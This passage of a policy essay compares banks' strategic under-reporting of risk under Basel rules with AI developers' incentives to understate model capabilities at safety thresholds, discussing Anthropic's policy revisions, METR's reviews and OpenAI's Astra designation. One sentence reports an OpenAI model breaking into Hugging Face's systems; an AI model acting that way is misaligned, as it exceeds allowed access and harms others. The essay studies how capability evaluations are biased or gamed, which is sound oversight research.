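In practice, when the same company had loans of both kinds in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower for the loans where it affected capital. Correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement on a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

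The loans with lower default estimates were not safer. Between 2008 and 2012, banks predicted an average default probability of 1.8% for loans under the model-based rules, but between 2.1% and 3.0% defaulted each year. For loans with fixed weights, the banks predicted 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% defaulted each year.

The shortfall was also greatest where it saved the most capital. Under the Basel II formula, lowering a low default probability reduces the capital requirement much more than lowering a high one by the same amount. Behn and colleagues divided the loans under the model-based rules into four equal-sized groups and calculated how much capital the unsecured part of each group would have needed if the estimates had matched actual defaults.

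| Loans by reported default probability | Actual defaults as a multiple of the forecast | Capital per €100 lent, from reported figures | Capital per €100 lent, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| Second quarter | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| Third quarter | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Highest quarter | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

By this rough calculation, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans than the rules required, an increase of 76%.

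The banks may have known that these loans were risky. They charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans under the model-based rules and 7.9% on the others, and the difference remained between loans to the same borrower. But the credit register doesn't record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayments and company accounts, which they could do for only a small part of the sample.

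*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) uses American data to compare banks' estimates of default probability for syndicated loans, which several banks make together. The sample covers 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013, with estimates from 15 very large banks. Some banks were consistently above the median estimate for each loan and others consistently below it, and those below it tended to have less capital. The gap between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted assets by about a third.

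A bank that worries less about risk might both report lower risk estimates and hold less capital. To account for this, Plosser and Santos controlled for each bank's permanent characteristics, and the link between low capital and low estimates remained. They also found that low-capital banks' estimates explained less of the interest rates they charged than other banks' estimates did, which suggests that low-capital banks set rates using information they left out of their reports.

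One weakness of the American evidence is that some of the 15 banks were still in a trial period in which their estimates did not yet determine their capital, so they had less immediate incentive to understate risk. The bias was also concentrated among the safest borrowers in the German study but among riskier ones in the American study. Colliard suggests this may be because supervisors in the two countries audit banks differently.

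### VaR at banks short of equity

Market risk offers a more direct test, because a bank's trading results soon show whether its VaR was too low. If a bank takes more risk, its 1% VaR should rise, but its losses should still exceed that figure on only about 1% of days. Supervisors call each such day an exception.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations of exceptions at large American, European and Canadian institutions from 2002 to 2013. A correct model would produce 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54. Their average rose from 0.09 before 2007 to 1.52 between 2007 and 2009, then fell to 0.15 afterwards. In the quiet years, then, the banks reported more risk than they needed to. Colliard mentions earlier research with the same result, including one study suggesting that banks were trying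 to avoid the penalties for exceptions.

But when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, more than twice the average number. This comparison allows for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter.

The link between low equity and exceptions could also arise if banks unprepared for the crisis lost equity just as their models began to fail. To address this, Begley and colleagues used a step in the penalty rules. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year is in the "green zone", and a fifth moves it into the "yellow zone", where it faces closer scrutiny and higher capital charges. A bank that has just crossed the line already faces much of the penalty, so it has less to lose from another exception than a bank with four. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions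 in the next quarter as banks just below it, although the quality of their models is unlikely to change that abruptly. A bank with more exceptions may also just have a worse model, but the link between low equity and exceptions held when Begley and colleagues controlled for a bank's earlier exceptions.

An AI capability threshold is also a step, so this may be the banking result closest to the AI case. It suggests that banks' reports depended partly on which side of a regulatory line the banks were on. It also supports the use of penalties, because the banks with the most to lose from another exception seem to have been more careful. The reported figures were least reliable when supervisors most needed them, since the link between low equity and exceptions was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress.

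### Four ways to lower an estimate

Banks had four main ways to reduce their measured risk. They could choose a more lenient model, choose data that gave a lower result, move into assets whose risk the model underestimated, or time the approval of a model to their advantage.

The best evidence on the choice of model comes from *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, which searched the public reports of 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019 for details of their VaR models. Banks could use historical simulation, which applies past price movements to the current portfolio, or Monte Carlo simulation, which generates a large number of random scenarios. Banks that used Monte Carlo reported about 10% more risk. For the ten-day VaR that the capital rules require, a bank could model ten days directly or multiply its one-day VaR by the square root of ten, which turns $10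 million into $31.6 million. The multiplication gave figures about 13% higher.

The amount of price data made a larger difference. The rules required at least one year, and banks that used more reported about 50% more risk, probably because a longer record usually includes some turbulence. Outside volatile periods, banks that reported less risk did not have frequent exceptions, so they could hold less capital without being penalized. Banks with little equity were on average 30% less likely to make the conservative choices.

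Banks with little equity were also less likely to model the ten days directly, which doesn't fit this account because the study links direct modelling to lower VaR. The finding on simulation is stronger in the version now in press. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026) reports that banks using the more lenient simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported less of it.

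A bank can also be selective about what it puts into an approved model. Begley and colleagues found that reported VaR followed past market volatility less closely when a bank had little equity, which suggests that such banks used their discretion over the volatility figures. Lenders have similar discretion over what bankers call soft information. A loan officer may know that a company's managers are struggling but leave this out of the rating. The supervisor can check the company's accounts but will find it hard to detect the omission.

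German data show that a risk model that worked on a bank's old loans can be less accurate on its new ones. Behn and colleagues compared loans made in the year before Basel II with loans made in the year after it, all of them under the model-based rules. By 2010, banks' estimates had understated actual defaults by about one percentage point more for the later loans than for the earlier ones. Loans with fixed risk weights showed no such difference. When a portfolio moved to the model-based rules, banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers, and a supervisor could easily have noticed if they had.

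The rule changed banks' actual risk as well as the risk they reported. Banks that adopted models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, particularly to companies with low estimated default probabilities, for which the estimates were least accurate. This did not require planning. If several banks assess a company and the most optimistic one offers the best terms, that bank will tend to win the borrowers it has misjudged, which economists call the winner's curse. Behn and colleagues also cite the economist Viral Acharya's argument that low risk weights made mortgage-backed securities so attractive to banks that the securities endangered the whole financial system.

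*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After a bank received approval for its models, its risk-weighted assets fell by 2.9% of its total assets, which raised the average bank's capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points. Regulators had intended some reduction as a reward for adopting models. But the fall was larger at banks with little capital, in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers, and where supervisors had many such banks to oversee. Among banks that later failed, those without approved models reported rising risk beforehand, whereas weakly capitalised banks with approved models reported falling risk.

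A bank could gain by seeking early approval for the portfolios on which its models were most optimistic. This was difficult in Germany, where banks had to use a model internally for three years before approval and move nearly all their portfolios to approved models within about five years. The models that supervisors approved first were also better at identifying borrowers who would default. How banks time later revisions is unclear. *Banks’ Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2021) found that banks were slightly more likely to report a switch to a model with higher capital requirements, but a 2022 draft with a revised sample, *Banks Next Top Model*, found that they were less likely to do so.

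### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase changed a VaR model in early 2012, while losses were building on its very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The position was held by the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits. Other traders called Bruno Iksil, who handled the position, the London Whale. The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion, one of the largest trading losses in its history.

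The main public inquiry into JPMorgan's 2012 trading losses was the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). According to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*, JPMorgan avoided its own risk limits by changing how it measured risk, with approval from as high up as the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. In April 2012, the bank used its new model to report an average value at risk (VaR) of $67 million for its Chief Investment Office in the first quarter. In May, it went back to the old model and restated the figure for the same trades as $129 million.

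Part of the difference probably came from a spreadsheet error. To measure how much a price had moved, the new model's spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new prices, but it divided by their sum. If a price rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%. The bank's own review, quoted in Financial Advisor, found that this probably had the effect of "muting volatility by a factor of two". The person who built the model had never built one like it, and the bank had not checked it rigorously. CFO reports that a risk committee approved the model, although the bank never upgraded its systems to automate the calculations.

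Naked Capitalism's *Senate "Whale" Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) gives a harsher interpretation, that the bank adopted the model knowing it would permit larger bets. The public evidence is compatible with something between the two interpretations. The mistake halved VaR, so the traders could carry on and few people had a reason to question the result. A mistake that doubled VaR would have restricted the traders and given them a strong reason to look for it. Honest mistakes can therefore bias an organisation's figures if it examines unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones. This could also happen with AI evaluations, since a fault in a test can lower a model's score.

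In February 2012 another of JPMorgan's risk measures projected a loss of $6.3 billion, but a senior risk manager dismissed it as "garbage", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*. The regulator had received reports of hundreds of breaches of the bank's risk limits, but its officials were concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. One of them later agreed at a Senate hearing that the new measure should have been a red flag. Four months after withdrawing the model, JPMorgan made another revision that lowered VaR for the whole bank by 20%, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*.

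### Were the differences innocent?

Banks' risk figures can differ for good reasons. Some banks have safer borrowers, defaults are too rare for anyone to measure their probability exactly, and supervisors in some countries demand more caution. Regulators tried to isolate the effect of the models by asking many banks to assess the same assets.

In 2013 the Basel Committee published the results of an exercise in which banks applied their market risk models to identical hypothetical portfolios. For one diversified portfolio, their calculated capital requirements ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Some of the variation arose because supervisors apply different multipliers to value at risk, but the banks' modelling choices also contributed a great deal. Mariathasan and Merrouche mention an earlier British exercise with a common portfolio that also produced a wide range of capital requirements.

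The Committee's results for lending were more favorable to the banks. It attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in the banks' risk weights to real differences in their assets. When banks assessed the same borrowers, they mostly agreed on which were riskier but agreed less on how risky each one was. These disagreements could move a bank's capital ratio up to two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark.

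Honest banks that use different methods will also disagree, so a wide range of estimates doesn't by itself show that anyone was gaming the rules. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) finds that lenders' estimates for the same borrower differ partly because of their models and their private information. The exercises show that the rules left banks a lot of discretion. The evidence that banks used it strategically is that the low estimates came disproportionately from banks with the least capital, and that in Germany the estimates were least accurate where a low estimate saved the most capital.

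Sampling error is a poor explanation for that pattern. It is a more plausible explanation for why the German estimates were too low overall, because the data begin in a severe recession, when models built on calmer years would predict too few defaults. But the estimates were still too low in 2012, well into the recovery. In the same years, the same banks' estimates for loans with fixed risk weights were about right or slightly too high.

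Differences between national supervisors can't explain the German result either, since all the banks were in one country. Behn and colleagues tested whether strict supervision could have caused errors by stopping banks from updating models they knew were out of date. They compared two versions of the model-based rules. Under the version that gave banks more discretion, risk weights tended to be lower and losses higher, the opposite of what we would expect if rigid rules were the problem.

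The winner's curse is harder to dismiss, and Behn and colleagues accept that it may have contributed. They do not accuse the banks of fraud. Whatever the banks intended, they had less capital to absorb losses than regulators had planned.

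## Do thresholds give developers a reason to find less capability?

Banks that were short of capital tended to understate their risks, because a lower estimate saved them money. An AI developer also saves money when it tests its own model and finds less capability. The strength of this incentive depends on what the developer would lose by declaring that a model has crossed a threshold and what it risks by wrongly denying it.

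### A simple calculation

Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its new model has crossed a threshold. Declaring this costs C, which covers the extra safeguards, the delay and any lost sales. The developer could instead report, without good grounds, that the model is below the threshold. That costs nothing at first, but with probability q someone discovers that the report was unjustified, and the developer then loses F through lawsuits, departing customers and staff, or stricter regulation. The expected cost of the unjustified report is qF, so a developer that cared only about its own costs would declare the crossing only if

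qF > C.

If declaring costs 100 (C) and the chance of discovery is 0.1 (q), the penalty (F) must exceed 1,000, or ten times the cost of declaring.

The discovery happens only if an outsider tests the model, the tests bring out the ability, and other people then agree that the developer had no good reason to report "below". If the chances of these steps are 50%, 50% and 40%, q is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1.

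Experts are less likely to agree when a threshold is vague. Anthropic's biological threshold, for example, depends on whether a model would "significantly help" someone. Experts who accept the same test scores can still disagree about that, and then neither answer is clearly unjustified. If the chance of agreement drops from 40% to 20%, q halves and F must exceed 2,000.

Weak elicitation makes a test less likely to reveal the ability. Developer staff who tried only simple prompts may also have seen nothing alarming, so they can sincerely report that the model is below the threshold. If an outsider later finds the ability, the penalty for this mistake is probably smaller than it would be for deception.

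| Situation | C | q | F must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Vaguer threshold | 100 | 0.05 | 2,000 |
| Vaguer threshold, and tests half as likely to bring out the ability | 100 | 0.025 | 4,000 |
| Starting case, but the threshold requires a long pause | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 |

The same costs can influence how hard a developer looks for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a team has found no threshold crossing so far, but two more weeks of elicitation would have a 30% chance of finding one. If C is 100, the extra work has an expected cost of 30, plus the team's wages. A manager who considered only costs would stop testing, and the team could still describe its results truthfully.

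A developer can also save money by declaring late that a model has crossed a threshold. If safeguards cost 20 a month, a three-month delay saves 60. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the developer delayed to save money or to wait for better evidence.

This calculation leaves out the possibility that the people who make a determination care about safety for its own sake. It also leaves out the benefits that declaring a crossing can bring, such as public trust or a reputation for having a powerful model, which reduce the net cost and could even make it negative. And because C includes the safeguards themselves, cutting C to zero to remove the incentive would also remove most of the reason for having a threshold.

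### Pressure inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence that developers feel this incentive comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work on that company's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that there seemed to be "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities".

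The pressure concerned two of the higher thresholds in the old policy, one for chemical and biological weapons and one for AI research. People generally understood the policy to require Anthropic to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from state-backed thieves at these levels. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach these levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

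Declaring that a threshold had been crossed would therefore have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky thought this could do the company extreme damage with little visible benefit to the public. In the calculation, C was very large. He noticed similar pressure to judge that safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

Karnofsky also wrote, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls". He had an interest in making both statements. He led the rewriting of the policy and was defending the new version, so he had a reason to stress the old one's flaws, and as an employee he had a reason to deny that the company had made bad decisions. He is probably more reliable on whether the pressure existed than on whether it had any effect, because people under pressure can easily miss a small shift in their own judgement. Still, he was close to the decisions, and he volunteered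 an account that is unflattering to Anthropic.

When Anthropic was unsure about a lower threshold, it chose caution. In May 2025 it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, by Karnofsky's account, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this decision precautionary and says it could put the safeguards in place at reasonable cost. So the company chose caution where C was moderate, and its staff felt pressure to find less capability where C was very large. This fits the calculation, but the evidence comes from only two thresholds at one company.

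Anthropic also found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't establish whether they had passed it. Such ambiguity makes q small in the calculation.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI, the company had two main justifications. One was that a developer that slows down alone will only fall behind, and the other was the policy's perverse incentive. GovAI explains that reaching a higher threshold would have led to very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached one, which could have misled the public about the risk.

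The biggest change is that Anthropic no longer describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. That commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place, though an escape clause about competitors made it conditional. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry protect against state-backed thieves, and no longer promises to achieve this alone. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

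Version 3.0 also added two kinds of document. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall risk from its public models and from internal models that could pose significant additional risks. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly.

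These changes make it less burdensome for Anthropic to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky argues that staff will find it easier to be honest in Risk Reports if the company does not penalize itself excessively for reaching certain conclusions. Under the old policy, staff had to show that Anthropic had met a standard, whereas in a Risk Report they only have to describe the current risk, whatever its level.

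Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. It rejected this option because loose definitions would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

One objection is that Anthropic removed the pressure to find less capability by removing the consequence of crossing a threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and gave up a useful constraint, but that abandoning the commitments openly was better than breaking them silently later.

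GovAI also reacted badly at first, mainly because it thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. It later became more positive, partly because it had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. It still worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also points out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that its Risk Reports need independent review only under narrow conditions.

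Karnofsky goes further than GovAI and does not believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, the old requirement gave little protection at the higher thresholds but still distorted the work of the people assessing the models, and Anthropic lost less by dropping it than its critics fear. But if the prospect of having to stop also made staff take safeguards seriously, the loss could be considerable. Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked mainly because everyone at the company knew that its leaders supported a public goal. He compares the new goals to a runner's personal record, which motivates a runner more than the world record does, but he accepts that nobody yet knows whether the new goals will work as well as the old policy did.

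### One determination: automated AI research

Anthropic's judgements about AI research in 2026 show how a single determination developed over several stages. The AI research threshold is meant to mark the point at which AI speeds up its own development so much that other dangers could arrive very quickly. Its wording changed twice that year.

| Policy | When a model crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
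| Before February 2026 | Two levels: the model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic; or it can dramatically accelerate progress |
| Version 3.0, February 2026 | The model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one |
| Version 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost; or Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation |

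Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) measures the doubling against the fastest extended progress the company had seen before AI contributed much to the research. If that progress was faster than the 2018–2024 average, the threshold could be harder to reach than in version 3.0. But the words "observes or expects" and "plausibly" make it easier to reach, because Anthropic can declare a crossing based on a forecast and doesn't have to prove the cause. The revision is therefore not a clear case of a company making a threshold harder for its models to reach.

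Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold improvement. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to achieve this. She assumes that better algorithms depend equally on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments. Labor would then have to increase by roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take about nine times the labor. Because researchers would also use up the easy discoveries sooner,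 she puts the figure at perhaps ten, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Whether a model has crossed the threshold can thus depend on these assumptions and on people's impressions of their own productivity.

#### From February to August

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, had already shown a weakness in this kind of evidence. Anthropic argued there that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, based partly on a survey of staff about how they used Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report in May and found the evidence inadequate because the survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR further objected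 that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate greatly without being fully automated.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone. But it agreed that the risk was very low, because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests had saturated by then, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated that the pace had less than doubled.

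According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also saw a private version, which was less definite. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used other figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

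The public statement was compatible with an estimate of 1.97, which is below the threshold of two. But nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2%. When an estimate is this uncertain and this close to the threshold, the odds that the model has crossed it may be close to even, and readers can't tell that from a yes-or-no statement. Anthropic reported its model as below the threshold because it believed the estimate was probably too high. Readers of the public version could not judge that reason because they did not see the estimate.

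#### The November reviews

On 5 November METR published two documents based on several months of work and a large amount of private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

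Anthropic had the right to remove private information from METR's text, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public unable to check either side's judgement. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

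Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

Anthropic's position changed within days. On 2 November it filed an amended S-1, the document a company must submit to American regulators before it sells shares to the public. It wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (Yang, 2026), a story for the Chinese news site DoNews, adds that the company had not determined that any current model exceeded the threshold and was still examining the data. In a further amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

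The sequence has an innocent explanation. Progress was fast, the estimate was already near two in the summer, and by November the company had several more months of data. Anthropic also did things that would make little sense if it wanted to hide the acceleration. It gave METR the private version of its report, which is how the discrepancy became known. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down.

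A less favorable reading is that Anthropic declared the crossing only once outsiders had questioned its earlier statement or were about to. Anthropic had reviewed METR's text for redactions, so it knew the findings before publication. The policy in force in August already allowed a determination based on expected progress, so Anthropic could have made one earlier if it had expected a doubling at that time. Outsiders cannot observe what a company expected, so they are unlikely to be able to show that it waited too long.

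Anthropic's incentives had also changed by November. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold no longer implied a pause. The measures Anthropic planned for that level were mostly goals it had already set itself, such as research into stronger security, central records of its AI development and reports that outsiders would review. The securities filing may have made silence riskier, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. Yang observes that, with the disclosure, Anthropic supported its claims about its technical lead while warning investors that new safety constraints could slow its business. So we can't infer from this determination how Anthropic would have behaved under the old policy, when it faced the pressure that Karnofsky described.

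### Developers that declared a crossing

OpenAI's treatment of its Astra model is the clearest evidence against the idea that developers avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had come to this view only the night before, after several days of tests and advice from experts. It did not wait until it was sure, even though a Critical model needs safeguards while still in development.

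On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold, though more testing could have given it a reason to withdraw the warning. The decision was largely up to people who would have to answer for its cost. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

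The designation affected customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new safeguards could mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT might have to review the flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's interface for software developers would stop.

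A sceptic could still argue that Astra fits the calculation. OpenAI released the model with stronger protections on 3 September, two days after the designation and less than a month after the first warning, so the threshold did not keep it off the market for long. If OpenAI had denied the capability, it would probably have been found out, because thousands of security specialists would soon have tried a widely available model. The penalty would have been unusually severe so soon after another OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Some customers would also pay for a model that can find unknown security flaws on its own.

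These considerations suggest that a developer will declare a crossing more readily in cybersecurity, where others would soon discover a false denial, than in AI research, where most of the evidence is inside the company. They don't show that OpenAI acted from self-interest. Astra is a counterexample to the claim that a developer will always conclude that it is below a threshold that would burden it, but it is weaker evidence about thresholds that outsiders can't easily test.

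Anthropic has also published unfavorable findings about itself. In its August Risk Report, it disclosed that its filters for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). No one at the company noticed during the eleven months this lasted. Anthropic then revised its February verdict on this risk for the worse. In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". A company that always chose the most flattering assessment would have done neither, although both ratings remained at the low end of the scale.

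### Safeguards that thresholds produced

Thresholds have also led companies to adopt safeguards that they probably would not have adopted otherwise. Anthropic's researchers prioritized classifiers that block requests about chemical and biological weapons, largely because the company's safety policy required models to withstand jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached its present level of protection without a policy very similar to this one.

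Much of the difficulty was organisational. One team had to build the classifiers into the company's products. Others had to keep them fast and cheap, handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, decide which customers to exempt, and make sure partners who sold access to the models used the same classifiers. They had different managers and different views of the danger. A public requirement gave them a common goal that a senior officer could follow up on.

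Anthropic also wrote a report in 2025 explaining why it believed its safeguards met the standard. Afterwards, when someone proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to justify the change in the next update. The requirement thus discouraged some risky changes without forbidding them.

The effect on security was more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how much data can leave its systems, which makes its models harder to steal. But Karnofsky worries that this focus drew attention away from many small improvements that would have protected the company more broadly. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by skilled employees with authorised access. Karnofsky thought that preventing such theft was unrealistic in the time available, and that the standard was achievable but not very ambitious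 if it excluded it.

He was also unsure whether the protection against jailbreaks was worth all the effort. But thresholds have enough benefits that removing them would also do harm. In his experience, they work best when the required safeguard is difficult but possible. This fits the calculation, because a developer that can meet the requirement with moderate effort has less reason to deny that it has crossed the threshold.

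### Telling distortion from honest uncertainty

A developer could underestimate a model's capability because of its incentives or because capability is hard to assess. The banking studies separated these two causes by checking whether errors varied with the bank's interests. Researchers could look for similar patterns in AI developers' assessments.

Honest errors should include both overestimates and underestimates of capability. The incentive to find less capability would look weak if developers declared threshold crossings that later evidence did not support about as often as they missed real ones. Anthropic's May 2025 precaution may be an example of the first error and its August 2026 report an example of the second, but better evidence could change either classification.

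A self-interested developer's errors should also grow as crossing a threshold becomes more burdensome. Anthropic's new policy doesn't provide a clean test of this. It made a crossing less burdensome in February 2026, and the company declared one nine months later, but over the same period its models became far more capable and it rewrote the threshold. Either change could explain the declaration. A cleaner comparison would have the same people judge the same evidence, with consequences for their company in only some cases. For example, staff at one developer could assess a competitor's model alongside their own without knowing which was which.

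Differences between private and public estimates are also informative. Researchers who studied American banks found signs that low-capital banks set interest rates using information that they left out of their risk reports. The difference between the two versions of Anthropic's August report is similar but milder. The company left out how close it thought it was to the threshold, but it did not conceal a belief that it had crossed it.

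A team's conclusions will also lean low if it repeats tests that come out high but accepts low results at once, even if every test is sound. The same is true if it tends to stop elicitation just before a score reaches a threshold. To detect this bias, someone would need records of every test, including those the team abandoned, and its reasons for stopping.

Even with such records, researchers would have very few cases to study. Only about a dozen AI developers have frameworks, and few of their models have come close enough to a threshold for it to be unclear whether they crossed it. By comparison, Behn and colleagues had data on 1,603 banks. Suppose that honest developers are equally likely to err on either side. Four determinations would then all be too low by chance once in 16 times, so that result would only be suggestive of bias. With 1,000 determinations, a researcher could detect a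 far smaller bias, because the probability that honest errors would fall on the low side 550 times or more is below one in 1,000.

The few known cases are also not a random sample. We know about the August estimate because Anthropic let METR see the private version. Developers that allow such access may be more careful than those that don't, in which case the public record understates the problem. The record could also overstate it, since disputed determinations attract more attention than accepted ones.

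AI researchers also have no independent record, like the German figures on loan defaults, to check their results against. A model may have a dangerous ability and still never contribute to a catastrophe, because the safeguards worked or nobody tried to use the ability.

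## Can training and testing spoil the measurement?

Even a developer that resists the incentive to find less capability has to judge its model by test scores. A score can diverge from the model's actual ability even when everyone involved is honest, because training changes how a model answers and testers rarely see everything it can do.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure by what breaks the link between a goal (G) and the measure people use for it (M). For a capability threshold, G is a model's real ability and M is its score.

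Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. If M = G + error, anyone who selects unusual scores also selects unusual errors. Suppose a developer has many versions of a model, and their real abilities average 50 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 5. The test's error has the same standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a version's ability is halfway between its score and 50. If the threshold is 42 and the developer picks a version that scored 40, its real ability is probably about 45. That is above the threshold, even though the test had no bias and nobody cheated.

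The damage depends on how common large errors in the score are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a bell curve, selecting for a higher score does little harm. But if very large errors are common enough, a higher score among the top scores goes with less of the goal.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure tracks its target in the ordinary range but fails to outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. Similarly, scores on biology questions may be a good guide to practical usefulness among models that only answer questions, but a model that can also operate a computer might help an attacker much more at the same score. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that such new abilities may need separate assessment, even if the model looks less capable on standard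 tests.

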